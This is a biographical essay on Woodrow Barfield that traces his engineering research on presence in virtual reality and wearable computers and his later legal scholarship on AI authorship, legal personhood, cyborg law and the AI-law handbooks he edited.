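# Woodrow Barfield: from engineering professor to scholar of AI law

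## Engineering research on virtual reality and wearable computers

Woodrow Barfield is an American engineer and legal scholar. He spent the first part of his career studying how people use virtual reality and wearable computers, and later wrote and edited books on the law of artificial intelligence. His engineering research is relevant to the law because disputes about intelligent machines often depend on what a person could perceive and control, which Barfield researched for years before he studied law.

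Barfield's field was human factors, the branch of engineering that studies how people perceive, think and act when using machines, in order to design machines that suit them. Virtual reality is a computer-generated environment that surrounds the user's senses and responds to the user's movements. Researchers in the 1990s usually called it a "virtual environment", a term they also applied to scenes on projection screens or desktop monitors. Augmented reality adds computer-generated images or sounds to the user's view of the real world. A wearable computer sits on the body and is meant for use while the wearer does something else. Most of Barfield's experiments concerned presence, the feeling of being inside a virtual environment rather than in the room where one's body is.

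### From Purdue to the University of Washington

In the mid-1980s Barfield was a graduate student in industrial and systems engineering at Purdue University, working on how to make computers easier to use. Barfield (2015) recalls in the preface to *Cyber-Humans* that every system of that period had a human in it, who either gave manual input or exercised supervisory control, which means watching over an automatic process and stepping in when necessary. Office space for graduate students was short, so he shared an office with students of aeronautical engineering, manufacturing and robotics, who wanted to build systems with no human in them. He describes his conversations with them as his first introduction to robotics and artificial intelligence. Most engineers then saw technology as a tool for humans, and Barfield's own thinking changed only later. He wrote this account some thirty years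 afterwards, to introduce a book about people and intelligent machines, and hindsight may have sharpened the contrast between his aims and those of his officemates.

Barfield earned a doctorate in engineering at Purdue and then took a faculty position. The fullest short account of his later career is *Professor Woodrow (Woody) Barfield*, a biography on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit organisation concerned with technological risks. It lists him as a professor of industrial and systems engineering at the University of Washington in Seattle and director of the Sensory Engineering Laboratory there, but gives no dates for the doctorate or either post. In 1995 he was publishing from the Laboratory for Interactive Computer Graphics and Human Factors in the university's Department of Industrial Engineering, which may have been the Sensory Engineering Laboratory under an earlier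 name.

At Washington he also received the National Science Foundation's Presidential Young Investigator Award, a research award for academics early in their careers. The Lifeboat Foundation's biography of Barfield does not give the year. Several of his papers acknowledge National Science Foundation grant DMC-8857851 but do not identify it as the award, so the year remains uncertain. The biography also names him as a senior editor of *Presence: Teleoperators and Virtual Environments*, the MIT Press journal that published much of his group's work. A teleoperator is a machine that a person controls from a distance, and the journal's title reflects how closely researchers then linked the feeling of being at a remote site with the feeling of being in a simulated one.

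### Display features and the feeling of being there

Virtual reality equipment in the early 1990s was expensive and slow, so designers had to choose which features to pay for. One way to choose was to test which features made people feel present in a virtual environment. Hendrix and Barfield reported two such experiments in March 1995 in *Presence in Virtual Environments as a Function of Visual and Auditory Cues*. In 1996 they published two articles in the journal *Presence*, one on visual displays and one on sound.

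Twelve university students, six men and six women with an average age of 27, took part in the visual experiment. Each sat in front of a six-by-eight-foot rear-projection screen and used a mouse to move through a computer-generated room ten metres square. The room contained realistically sized objects such as tables, a bookshelf, a photocopier and a soda machine. In one comparison, the students saw the room either flat or in stereo, with a slightly different image for each eye. They wore stereo glasses in both conditions so that the glasses would not reveal which condition they were in. In another comparison, the researchers switched head tracking on or off. With tracking on, a magnetic sensor followed the head as it moved sideways, forwards or up and down, and the computer redrew the scene to match. The sensor did not register turns of the head because the screen stayed in one place.

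The students explored each version of the room for as long as they liked and then answered a questionnaire. For the main question, they rated their presence from 1, meaning none, to 100, meaning the level they felt in the real world. They answered other questions, such as how realistic the room looked, on a five-point scale.

The experiment on sound used the same kind of room and sixteen students, fourteen of them men. They listened through headphones to a radio playing light rock and, every ten seconds, to somebody buying a can from the soda machine. In the "spatialized" version, the sounds seemed to come from particular places in the room. The averages on the 100-point scale were as follows.

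| Feature | Presence without it | Presence with it | Did rated realism rise significantly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereo images | 47.67 | 63.58 | No |
| Head tracking | 43.33 | 63.33 | Yes |
| Spatialized sound, against silence | 45.45 | 56.09 | No |
| Spatialized sound, against ordinary sound | 50 | 60 | No |

All four gains in presence were statistically significant. The students also compared three settings of the geometric field of view, the angle of the virtual scene that the computer draws. A narrow angle magnifies the scene, as a zoom lens does. On the five-point scale, where 1 was the strongest presence and 5 the weakest, the average was 3.92 at 10 degrees and 2.42 at both 50 and 90 degrees. At 10 degrees, people complained that the room felt cluttered and that they kept bumping into things.

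Surprisingly, as the last column of the table shows, stereo images made the students feel more present and more able to reach in and grasp an object without making the room look more real. Several students mentioned ghosting, a faint double image that blurred nearby objects. Hendrix and Barfield concluded that presence depends less on how lifelike the picture is than on how realistically the environment and the user interact. The students' behaviour with head tracking fits that conclusion. When it was on, they stood on their chairs to see the tops of things, crouched, and leaned to look around objects. This is perhaps better evidence than the ratings, because nobody had asked them to do it. Hendrix and Barfield suspected that their wording had affected the realism ratings for sound, since people may take "realistic" to mean "looks realistic", in which case adding the noise of a soda machine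 would not change their answer.

It is unclear how far the ratings can be trusted. The students could switch between versions of the room while they filled in the questionnaire, which made comparison easy but also revealed which feature the researchers were varying. A student who had just seen head tracking switched on could guess which answer the experimenter hoped for. The samples were small and consisted of students, and the tables for the sound experiment list sixteen respondents for some questions and eleven for others. The students had nothing to do in the room except wander, which Hendrix and Barfield themselves considered a weakness, and they recommended that later experiments give people a task.

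They did check for consistency. One version of the room, with stereo, head tracking and a 50-degree view, appeared in all three visual comparisons, and its average rating barely changed: 63.58, 63.33 and 64.25. This is evidence that the measure was reliable, meaning that it gave repeatable results under equivalent conditions. Validity, meaning that a measure captures what it is supposed to, is harder to establish. In *Experience of Presence in Virtual Environments*, a review for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, Youngblut (2003) explained that presence had no precise definition or underlying theory against which to test a questionnaire. The consistent ratings from the twelve participants could reflect how much they liked the display rather than a feeling of being elsewhere.

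Barfield's group soon obtained a result that did not fit the earlier finding. In *The Sense of Presence and Performance within Virtual Environments* (Hendrix, Brandt and Barfield, 1995), ten people guided a virtual stylus along a three-dimensional wire on a monitor, keeping it as close to the centre as they could. Stereo images and head tracking both made them more accurate, but neither increased presence as measured by a questionnaire. The display was smaller than the earlier projection screen and the task demanded close attention, so the two findings do not strictly contradict each other, but they show that a display feature did not always have the same effect on presence.

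A later wire-tracing study, *Effects of stereopsis and head tracking on performance* (Barfield, Hendrix and Bystrom, 1999), measured only performance. It again used ten people, and recorded how long the tracing took and how often the stylus strayed off the wire. Stereo images shortened only the time, and head tracking reduced only the errors. These measures avoid the problem of self-report and give designers more definite guidance, since the better feature depends on whether the job requires speed or accuracy. However, they cannot show whether anybody felt present.

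### How fast and how sharp a display needs to be

A virtual environment is a series of still pictures, and the update rate is the number of new pictures the computer produces per second. Motion looks jerky at low rates, but high rates used computing power that was scarce in 1995, so it was useful for designers to know how low the rate could go. In *Presence as a Function of Update Rate Within Virtual Environments*, Barfield and Hendrix (1995) tested rates of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 updates per second on thirteen people. Participants searched a virtual Stonehenge for a rune on one of the stones, then answered questions about presence.

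Reported presence was significantly lower at 5 and 10 updates per second than at 20 and 25. At 15 it was about the same as at the two higher rates. This suggested that a designer could run the simulation at 15 and save the remaining computing power without losing presence. In a follow-up, *Presence in virtual environments as a function of type of input device* (1998), eight people explored a virtual Stonehenge at 10, 15 or 20 updates per second, using either a joystick or a SpaceBall, a ball-shaped controller for moving in three dimensions. The controller made no difference to presence, and 15 updates per second again appeared to be the critical value.

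Thirteen participants were enough to show that 5 and 10 updates per second were worse. The experiment detected no difference between 15 and 25, but this is weaker evidence, because a small experiment can easily miss a modest effect. The threshold was also measured with only one kind of scene and task, on the displays of the time. Participants in the first Stonehenge study answered thirteen questions, which the researchers sorted into three groups: presence, ease of navigation, and awareness of the real surroundings. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. The grouping is plausible but tentative, because the study had only as many participants as questions.

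Both studies took the equipment as given and examined how people responded to it. In the same year, *Comparison of Human Sensory Capabilities with Technical Specifications of Virtual Environment Equipment* (Barfield, Hendrix and colleagues, 1995) used three surveys to compare what people can detect and tell apart with what the available devices could deliver. It covered sight, hearing, touch and kinesthesia, the sense of how one's limbs are placed and moving. The comparison showed the limits of the equipment without asking anyone how present they felt.

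In a design paper in the same 1995 conference volume as Hendrix and Barfield's, Akitoshi Yoshida, Jannick Rolland and John Reif put the sharpness of human vision at about one arc minute, a sixtieth of a degree, and the resolution of the miniature screens in headsets at typically 300 to 500 pixels in each direction. If 400 pixels span a 50-degree view, each covers seven and a half arc minutes, which is several times coarser than the eye can resolve at its centre. A wider view on the same screen is coarser still.

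Engineers can use a comparison of this sort to find where a device falls short of the human body, but not to learn which shortfalls users will mind. In the field-of-view experiment, for example, a 90-degree view produced no more presence than a 50-degree one, although it is closer to natural vision. Engineers therefore needed both kinds of research, despite the weaknesses of the questionnaires.

### A model of presence, and its critics

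By 1999 the group had enough results to attempt a theory. *A Conceptual Model of the Sense of Presence in Virtual Environments* (Bystrom, Barfield and Hendrix, 1999) combined their earlier ideas with those of Mel Slater, a British computer scientist who had a rival account. Slater distinguished presence, which is a state of mind, from immersion, which is a property of the equipment that an engineer can measure directly, such as its resolution or the number of senses it reaches. Barfield's group had argued that presence depends on fidelity, meaning how closely the changes in sight, sound and touch when the user moves match those in the real world.

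In the combined model, better equipment increases immersion, which improves the fidelity of what reaches the senses. The user must also give the environment enough attention, and only then may come to treat it as an actual place. An engaging task draws more attention and so strengthens presence indirectly, which would explain why the researchers had wanted to give their wandering students something to do. Bystrom and colleagues' boldest claim was that people need some presence to perform a task at all, though they did not claim that more presence improves performance. They called this a working model and expected to correct it.

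Four years later, the link between presence and performance was still unsettled. Youngblut gathered nearly seventy measures of presence and more than a hundred experiments. Of 83 findings on presence and task performance, 42 showed a significant correlation, but there was no evidence on whether one caused the other. Researchers also had not agreed on a theory or a common measure. Barfield's experiments therefore belong to an early period, when researchers were still working out what they were measuring. Their concrete results, such as the behaviour that head tracking provoked and the errors it prevented, are probably more durable.

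### Virginia Tech, wearable computers and the engineering books

Barfield also held a post at Virginia Tech in Blacksburg, Virginia, though the Lifeboat Foundation's biography does not mention it. The 1999 paper on the model of presence lists him there, with a university email address. *The Effect of Communication Style on Task Performance and Mental Workload* (Nash, 2000), a master's thesis in industrial and systems engineering dated 10 August, names him as chairman of the examining committee. Neither document gives his rank or the dates he held the post.

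Eric Nash's thesis also illustrates what wearable computers meant for human factors. Someone at a desk can give a computer full attention, but someone wearing one may be crossing a street or assembling a machine. Earlier studies had found that people did physical work less well while operating a wearable computer. Nash started from a psychological theory that the mind has separate resources for spatial and verbal work, so two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same resource. If this is right, the screen design should suit the wearer's task.

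Thirty people each used one of five versions of a voice-operated diary program, including one with picture buttons and one with a bare command line. They used it while building with blocks, subtracting digits or walking along a marked path, and also did each task without it for comparison. Performance on the tasks did not differ significantly between the versions, although it was consistently best with the picture buttons. With only six people per version, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate difference. Nash, the student whose experiment it was, nonetheless took the results as general support for picture buttons. Nash credited Barfield with the opportunity to enter the field and wrote of learning most from their casual afternoon conversations.

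By then Barfield had begun the editorial work that would later take up much of his career in law. He and Thomas Furness, a pioneer of virtual reality at the University of Washington, edited *Virtual Environments and Advanced Interface Design*, which Oxford University Press published in 1995. Barfield also co-wrote two chapters for the book. One, on augmented-reality displays, was written with others, and the other, about forty pages on presence and performance, was written with Slater and two other leading researchers on presence, Thomas Sheridan and David Zeltzer.

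Barfield's other major engineering collection was *Fundamentals of Wearable Computers and Augmented Reality*. He edited its first edition with Thomas Caudell, an engineer whom historians of the field usually credit with helping to coin the term "augmented reality". The two technologies belong together in practice because a wearable computer can attach information to whatever its wearer is looking at, though it has to do so without getting in the way.

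## Legal training and the law of cyborgs

As his engineering career developed, Barfield became interested in how technology, science and policy affect one another. In the preface to *Cyber-Humans*, he recounts that this interest led him to papers on intellectual property and on human rights for artificial intelligence, and that those papers led him to law school. He then took a master of laws (LLM) in intellectual property law and policy at the University of Washington, where he had been an engineering professor.

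Barfield earned his JD, the basic professional law degree in the United States, at the University of North Carolina, according to the opening footnote of *Intellectual Property Rights in Virtual Environments* (Barfield, 2006). The years of both his law degrees are uncertain, but he probably earned them between August 2000, when he was still chairing a thesis committee at Virginia Tech, and 2006, by which time he held both. According to the author note in *Cyber-Humans*, he was also an editor of the *Journal of Law, Technology & Arts*, which the University of Washington's law school publishes. By 2006 he was a non-resident fellow of the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford University.

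His early legal articles were closely related to virtual reality. In 2005 he wrote an article for *Presence*, the engineering journal of which he had been a senior editor, about the legal problems of software agents, programs that act on someone's behalf. *Commercial Speech, Intellectual Property Rights, and Advertising Using Virtual Images* (Barfield, 2006) discussed advertisers who insert computer-generated images into television, films and the view of the real world. The article on virtual environments, in the *Akron Law Review*, was the longest of these early pieces.

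### Can an avatar be an author?

An avatar is usually the figure that represents a player in a virtual world. Barfield used the word more broadly, to include software-controlled characters that act without a person's direction. In 2006, the law protected an avatar's owner. The terms of service of the online world Second Life, for example, let users keep the intellectual property in anything they made there, including their avatars. Barfield wanted to know what would happen once an avatar made something itself.

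This was a practical question because programmers were starting to build such characters with neural networks and genetic algorithms. A neural network stores what it learns as the strengths of many connections. A genetic algorithm repeatedly generates many candidate solutions, combines the better ones and discards the worse. With either method, a program can produce something that its programmer did not foresee and may not even know about, which makes it difficult to call the programmer the author.

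US copyright law protects original works of authorship fixed in a tangible form. Barfield thought an avatar's work would easily meet the fixation requirement, because a federal appeals court had held in 1993 that software loaded into a computer's working memory was permanent enough to count as fixed. An avatar would therefore fix its work as it made it.

In a 1991 case about telephone directories, the Supreme Court held that originality requires independent creation and a small amount of creativity, and it denied protection to listings arranged in a routine way. An avatar that follows fixed rules might fail this test for the same reason, but Barfield thought that one which learned and responded to events in the virtual world could pass.

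Authorship was the most difficult requirement. The Copyright Act does not expressly say that an author must be human, and the law treats an employer, even a company, as the author of what its employees create at work. But in 1997 an appeals court considered the *Urantia Book*, which both sides believed to be the words of celestial beings, and upheld the copyright only because humans had selected and arranged the revelations. Barfield saw a conflict between the two rules and expected it to grow as machines became more independent. He also asked whether someone could register an avatar as a corporation so that it could own the work of other avatars.

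The conflict is perhaps smaller than he suggested. The rule on employers gives a company the copyright in what its human employees create, but it doesn't show that something other than a human can create a work. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, took this view in March 2025, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had named an AI system as the sole author of a picture. The court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author, partly because the Act's provisions depend on an author having a lifespan, heirs and a signature.

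Barfield also considered treating an avatar's output as a joint work of the avatar and its programmer. The programmer would contribute the algorithms, and the avatar's contribution would depend on how much it had learned. But the statute defines joint authors as people who intend to merge their contributions, and an avatar would need intentions of its own to qualify.

The main objection in the literature concerned the purpose of copyright. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, writing in 1986, and Arthur Miller, in 1993, had argued that copyright exists to encourage authors to create, and that machines need no encouragement. Barfield replied that this might change, because an avatar with aims of its own might have to buy computing power and memory, or pay people to do tasks for it, and could then respond to the prospect of income. This reasonably answers the objection as Samuelson and Miller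 stated it, but it applies only to machines with aims of their own, and not to a program that writes novels on request whether or not anyone can own them.

### Legal personhood and the case against it

If only a person can be an author, the dispute depends on who counts as a person. Legal personhood is the ability to hold legal rights and duties. Humans and companies have it, but AI systems do not. These rights and duties can vary: a company, for example, can own property and sign contracts but cannot vote. Barfield drew here on the legal theorist Lawrence Solum, who argued in 1992 that asking whether something should be a legal person means asking whether it can and should have particular rights and duties.

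Barfield gave three reasons why the law denied personhood to the avatars of 2006: their abilities were narrow, they were not self-aware, and no machine had come close enough to human intelligence for a court to face the question. The first reason is much weaker now that general-purpose AI models can converse, write software and prove theorems. There is still no accepted test for self-awareness in a machine, so the second reason has not weakened much.

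He then asked whether intelligence could be the deciding factor, and compared avatars with three other groups. Great apes are intelligent and live in complex societies, but have no legal personhood. People with severe cognitive disabilities have it regardless of their abilities. Children have some legal rights and gain the rest as they grow up, while parents or the state act for them. Barfield suggested this as a possible model for avatars. He concluded that a system of rights based only on intellectual ability would be full of contradictions. The comparison supports this conclusion more than it supports rights for avatars. The law may protect people with cognitive disabilities because they are human and can suffer, and neither reason applies to software that is only intelligent.

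In the meantime, Barfield thought the existing rules were workable. Every machine has an owner, who pays for its power and network connection. An avatar's contracts bind its owner, who also has to compensate anyone the avatar harms. He still suggested that granting rights to intelligent machines might benefit the public, if only because the law could then regulate them. This is a weak argument, since governments regulate cars and medicines without making them persons.

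In *Cyber-Humans*, nine years later, Barfield still held that machines had no claim to personhood, because they had not developed far enough to argue for it. He contrasted them with Steve Mann, an engineer who wears computers that alter what he sees, and who was assaulted in a Paris restaurant in 2012 because he looked like a cyborg. Mann could sue his attackers because he was a natural person, while a machine in the same position could not. Barfield wrote that if a machine claimed to be sentient and then argued for rights, society would have reached a tipping point.

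Something close to this happened in 2022, when Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and reported that it had asked for a lawyer. Google rejected the claim and fired him, and the legal status of machines did not change. A chatbot learns from text in which people describe their feelings and demand their rights, so it can produce the same sentences without having feelings. Barfield's tipping point therefore also requires some reason to believe the machine's claims.

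Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made perhaps the strongest case against personhood in *Of, for, and by the people*, a 2017 article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law*. They accepted that a legislature could make an AI system a legal person, as it had done for companies, but they objected to the consequences. A manufacturer could pass its liability to a machine that had no money to pay damages and that no court could meaningfully punish, leaving the machine's victims without a remedy. This argument does not depend on how intelligent the machine is. It would be somewhat weaker if a machine could suffer, but Bryson and her colleagues thought that engineers could and should avoid building such machines.

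Ugo Pagallo, the Italian legal scholar with whom Barfield later edited handbooks, takes a position between the two. In *Vital, Sophia, and Co.* (2018), Pagallo distinguished full legal personhood from legal agency, the more limited capacity to perform acts with legal effect, such as making a contract for somebody else. He rejected full personhood for robots in the foreseeable future, but urged lawmakers to consider new forms of agency and liability in business law, where it can be hard to tell which of many people was responsible for what a machine did. Under this approach, lawmakers could solve the practical problems Barfield raised in 2006 without first deciding whether a machine is conscious.

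In September 2026, Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic member of Kentucky's House of Representatives, was introducing a bill to confirm that AI cannot be a person (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The bill would also prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability. Bryson and colleagues had warned of a similar danger, although they were mainly concerned with compensation.

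### Merging with machines

Half of *Cyber-Humans* is about personhood for machines, and the other half is about people who take machines into their own bodies. Barfield traces his interest in such people to his engineering laboratory, which aimed to integrate wearable computers and sensors fully with the human body. In 2001 he, Dwight Holland and Dawn Roberson published a chapter, *Computing Under the Skin*, which argued for implants to repair, replace and enhance parts of the body. By 2015 he thought they had been too cautious. In the first chapter of the book he confesses, half seriously, that he may have helped bring about the merger of humans and machines.

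The book's central claim is that people are turning into technology as well as using it. Human mental abilities have stayed about the same for thousands of years, while machines improve exponentially, according to what the inventor Ray Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns. Barfield concluded that machines could exceed human intelligence before the middle of the century, an event often called the Singularity. People would then have to merge with the machines or be surpassed by them, perhaps to the point of extinction.

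He was less definite about dates than this summary suggests. In one passage he expects machines to overtake people by mid-century and almost certainly by its end. In another he admits that he does not know whether this will happen but believes it will, and adds that an error of a century or two hardly matters compared with the age of the Earth. Such a wide margin is little help to legislators, who have to decide which laws to pass now. The publisher dropped most of this caution. Its press release, *The rise of the cyborgs* (2016), described the merger as inevitable and predicted that machines would overtake human intelligence within fifty years.

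In the preface, Barfield asks whether humanity should merge with machines, but in the first chapter he writes that the merger will be gradual and inevitable, and that humanity will not consciously decide on it. If so, the law can influence only how the merger happens, not whether it does. The argument from exponential growth is also stronger for computers than for implants, because faster chips do not make brain surgery safer and companies must test a medical device on patients before they can sell it.

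In March 2016, Barfield told Yueh-Hsuan Weng, who interviewed him for the Tech and Law Center, that humans were moving from using technology to becoming it. In an email interview that year with the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he said that whether a person was more cyborg than human depended on how much of the brain's information processing a device had taken over or enhanced, not on how many organs had been replaced.

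He also told the institute that his greatest worry was that our technological descendants might have values so different from ours that they would have lost what makes them human. He nevertheless supported further development. He wanted governments to fund the research and regulate the devices for safety, and he favoured open-source software so that outsiders could modify and improve them. He expected the first devices to be expensive and to go to patients who needed them. Prices would then fall, and healthy people would want the technology once those without it were at a disadvantage. That disadvantage could make people feel they had little choice, since someone who would rather not have an implant could still need one to find a job.

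### What counts as a cyborg

A law for cyborgs has to define the term. In everyday use, a cyborg is anyone whose body or mind depends on a mechanical or electronic device, including people with pacemakers. In *Cyber-Humans*, Barfield distinguished cyborgs, whose technology has to compute something, from bionic humans, whose enhancements are only mechanical or biological. By this definition, someone with an artificial hip is bionic, while someone with a brain implant that processes signals is a cyborg.

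The number of cyborgs depends heavily on how the term is defined. Barfield repeats an estimate that 25 million Americans have some artificial part. Counting only people with a device that enhances or replaces a brain function, he puts the number in the thousands.

He gave several examples of why the distinction could matter in court. British law defines disability by a long-term impairment that makes daily activities substantially harder. It is unclear whether this describes someone whose artificial limb outperforms a natural one, or whether an employer who prefers a cyborg with an IQ of 260 to an unenhanced applicant with an IQ of 120 is discriminating. Neil Harbisson, an artist who sees only in shades of grey, has an antenna attached to his skull that turns colours into sounds, and after a long dispute the British authorities let him wear it in his passport photograph. Barfield argued that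 anyone who tried to pull off the antenna could be committing battery, the legal wrong of touching a person without consent. Courts had already held that touching the cane someone is walking with can count as touching the person, so existing law seems to need little adjustment in this example.

Barfield refined the definition in *Cyborgs and Law*, a short paper in the conference proceedings that Michałowska (2022) edited as *Crossing the Border of Humanity*. There he described two types of cyborg, those who wear the technology on the surface of the body and those who have it implanted. He gave five marks for the implanted kind:

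1. The technology works as a closed loop, meaning that it measures what the body is doing and adjusts its own action in response.
2. It increases the computing ability of the body or mind.
3. Its owner can upgrade both the hardware and the software.
4. Increasingly, it lets the person control other devices by thought, such as an artificial arm.
5. It is wireless.

The first two marks were already in the 2016 interviews. The other three describe where the technology was heading more than what makes someone a cyborg, and Barfield did not say whether a device must have all five. He had earlier accepted the pacemaker as cyborg technology, though it does not let anyone control an arm by thought. The third and fifth marks matter most for the law, because someone else may be able to gain access to a device that receives new software over a wireless connection.

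### The law of cyborg bodies and minds

In the 2022 paper, Barfield divided the subject into a law of cyborg bodies and a law of cyborg minds. For bodies, he began with the right to bodily integrity, which protects people against significant interference without their consent. Several American states had already used this idea to stop employers from making a microchip implant a condition of employment.

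Much of the rest is intellectual property law. An inventor can obtain a utility patent for how a device works and a design patent for how it looks, provided the appearance is new and does not simply follow from the function. Copyright may protect sculptural features that are separable from the device's practical use. These rules determine what the maker of an artificial arm can own. The wearer surely has a more urgent question, which the rules do not settle: whether the maker can control a patented part of the wearer's body, for instance by refusing to let anyone else repair it.

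To protect the mind, Barfield relied on rights that other scholars had proposed or courts had begun to develop. Cognitive liberty is the freedom to control one's own mental processes. Mental integrity is the mind's equivalent of bodily integrity. Psychological continuity would protect a person's identity from changes that someone else makes. He connected these to existing rights, such as the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, but left open whether privacy law covers data inside a person's head. He also returned to his 2006 question in a new form, asking who the inventor is when software from another company runs in a brain implant and helps the implant's owner to invent something.

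His main example was an artificial hippocampus. This part of the brain is essential for forming new memories, and Alzheimer's disease damages it early. Theodore Berger and colleagues at the University of Southern California had been developing a prototype that records brain cell activity on one side of the damaged area, calculates the signals that healthy tissue would have produced, and delivers them to the cells on the other side.

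Barfield first considered a memory implant as a medical device, meant to restore a patient's lost ability, which raises the familiar legal questions of safety and consent. He then imagined a later version in a healthy person who wants a better memory or a different one. The hardware might be almost the same, but the surgery would no longer be medically necessary, and the implant would raise new questions about fairness to people without one. Finally, he supposed that a third party gained access to the implant. An intruder could then perhaps read or alter the person's memories, so a fault in computer security would become a violation of freedom of thought.

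The example is useful because no single step looks like a decision to open the mind to outsiders. It also shows a problem with Barfield's 2016 advice that outsiders should be able to modify cyborg technology. The two positions are compatible if the owner has to agree to each change, but someone with a failing memory may not be able to give or remember that agreement.

The last problem in the paper is self-incrimination. People accused of a crime do not have to help the prosecution prove it. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protect this right, and the European Court of Human Rights treats it as part of a fair trial. An implant that records brain activity could provide evidence against the accused even if they stayed silent. Barfield pointed to judges who had indicated that pacemaker data could serve as evidence, and to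 a murder case in India in which a judge relied on a brain scan to conclude that the suspect had knowledge only the killer could have.

The Indian example is weaker than it appears in the paper. In 2010, India's Supreme Court held in *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* that compulsory tests of this kind violate the right against self-incrimination. American law is less certain, because the Fifth Amendment protects testimony but not physical evidence such as a blood sample. A recording from an implant is like blood because a machine can take it from the body without the person's cooperation, but it is also like testimony because it may reveal what the person knows.

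The technology's limits also delay the need for courts to decide. In *Cyber-Humans*, Barfield had described a Yale University experiment that used brain scans to reconstruct the faces people were looking at. The method worked only on what was active in the brain at the time. To recover a stored memory, an investigator would first have to get the suspect to recall it, which is closer to questioning a witness than to taking a blood sample.

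## Handbooks on AI law, work with Ugo Pagallo and current roles

Much of Barfield's later work in law has been editing handbooks, which are collections of chapters by specialists that survey a field for students, researchers and practitioners. The editor chooses the topics, the contributors and the order of the chapters. In an old subject such as contract law, an editor can follow convention for most of these choices. AI law had no such convention when Barfield began, so in choosing the chapters he was also proposing what the subject should include.

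An editor has less control over what contributors argue than over which topics they cover. In the preface to *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law of Algorithms* (2021), Barfield described his goal as giving legal scholars a forum for their views. The handbooks are therefore better evidence of which questions he considered important than of how he would answer them.

### The first books with Pagallo

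Ugo Pagallo, a former lawyer, is professor of jurisprudence at the University of Turin. According to Georgetown Law, his main interests include AI, data protection and copyright, and his books include *The Laws of Robots: Crimes, Contracts, and Torts* (2013). He also served on an expert group that advised the European Commission on liability for new technologies. In 2019 the group concluded that the law could compensate people harmed by machines without making the machines legal persons. Pagallo's knowledge of European law and legal theory complemented Barfield's background in engineering and American intellectual property law.

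Barfield and Pagallo's first joint book, *Research Handbook on the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared on 28 December 2018, with 25 chapters by 32 authors. Its five parts introduce the subject and cover regulation, fundamental rights, intellectual property and applications. Barfield's opening chapter, *Towards a Law of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the lack of a standard definition of AI among computer scientists and lawyers. This matters because a statute has to define what it regulates. A broad definition may cover ordinary spreadsheets, while one tied to a particular technique may be out of date when engineers adopt another.

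In the same period, Barfield edited the *Research Handbook on the Law of Virtual and Augmented Reality* with Marc Jonathan Blitz, a constitutional law scholar at Oklahoma City University. Barfield and Pagallo then wrote a textbook, *Advanced Introduction to Law and Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

### From algorithms to humanoid robots

Barfield was the only editor of *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law of Algorithms*, which has 35 chapters in six parts. Its title page gives the year as 2021, although some later biographies give 2020. An algorithm is any step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, so the book could include the simple scoring formulas that some courts use in bail and sentencing decisions, as well as systems that learn. The longest part has ten chapters on business, regulation and decision-making, and about half of them concern decisions by governments.

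The preface also mentions algorithms in medical implants, a subject Barfield pursued with Sayoko Blodgett-Ford, an American technology lawyer. Blodgett-Ford had written for the 2018 handbook about whether an AI system should have a right to privacy. The two edited *Human Enhancement Technologies and Our Merger with Machines* (2021), a collection that began as a special issue of the journal *Philosophies*.

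The largest handbook, *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction* (2024), is about robots that people treat as social partners. Barfield, Yueh-Hsuan Weng and Pagallo edited its 46 chapters. Weng, a legal scholar at Kyushu University in Japan with a master's degree in computer science, had interviewed Barfield in 2016. Barfield wrote one of the chapters with Thomas Sheridan, with whom he had written about presence in 1995.

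In the opening chapter, *Introduction to the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction*, the three editors concentrate on expressive, humanoid robots that use AI and to which people attribute human qualities. Barfield (2024) gave the reason in a post on the publisher's blog, arguing that people seem hard-wired to treat machines as they treat one another. He wrote that they react to humanoid robots as if the robots had minds, and may even discriminate against them. He concluded that lawmakers should concentrate on the interaction between people and robots.

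This argument differs from the one about legal personhood because it depends on how people behave, not on what a machine experiences. Researchers can test it by experiment, as Barfield's group had done with virtual rooms. But the same behaviour could justify opposite laws, and Barfield's observation about human nature cannot settle which is right. If people become attached to robots, a legislature might protect the attachment or discourage designs that exploit it. The title of Simon Chesterman's chapter on legal personality refers to the "android fallacy", the mistake of thinking that a robot should have a person's legal status because it resembles one.

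Some of the book's examples raise more ordinary problems. AJung Moon and Jimin Rhim describe Jibo, a small social robot for the home. In October 2022 one Jibo's hardware still worked, but the robot could no longer do most of what its buyer had paid for because its smartphone app no longer recognised existing users or let them connect the robot to Wi-Fi. Moon and Rhim also report a 2015 poll of 325 people about whether a robot should bring a drink to Emma, an alcoholic. Most respondents thought it should not if Emma did not own the robot. Both examples concern who controls a machine in someone's home, which consumer law already partly covers and which can be addressed without a theory of robot minds.

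Barfield called the handbook the first book specifically on the law and regulation of human–robot interaction. The claim is plausible because the subject is so narrow, although Pagallo had published a book on the law of robots eleven years earlier.

### What changed in the second edition

Barfield and Pagallo (2025) published a second edition of the *Research Handbook on the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, subtitled *Current and Future Directions*, in June 2025. It has 31 chapters in four parts: the governance of AI; the interplay between AI and law; crimes, contracts, and torts; and business law with intellectual property. The third part's title, "Crimes, contracts, and torts", repeats the subtitle of Pagallo's 2013 book.

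Twelve of the original 32 authors returned, each for one chapter, and authors new to the handbook wrote the other 19. Florian Möslein's chapter on AI in company boardrooms is the only one with the same title in both editions. The table sorts chapters by their titles and leaves out the more general ones.

| Subject | Chapters in 2018 | Chapters in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems as persons or holders of rights | 3 | 0 |
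| Privacy and free speech | 3 | 0 |
| Intellectual property | 5 | 3 |
| Criminal law and evidence | 1 | 3 |
| Contracts, consumer law and consumer finance | 1 | 4 |
| Civil liability for harm | 0 | 2 |
| Competition, company law and tax | 2 | 3 |

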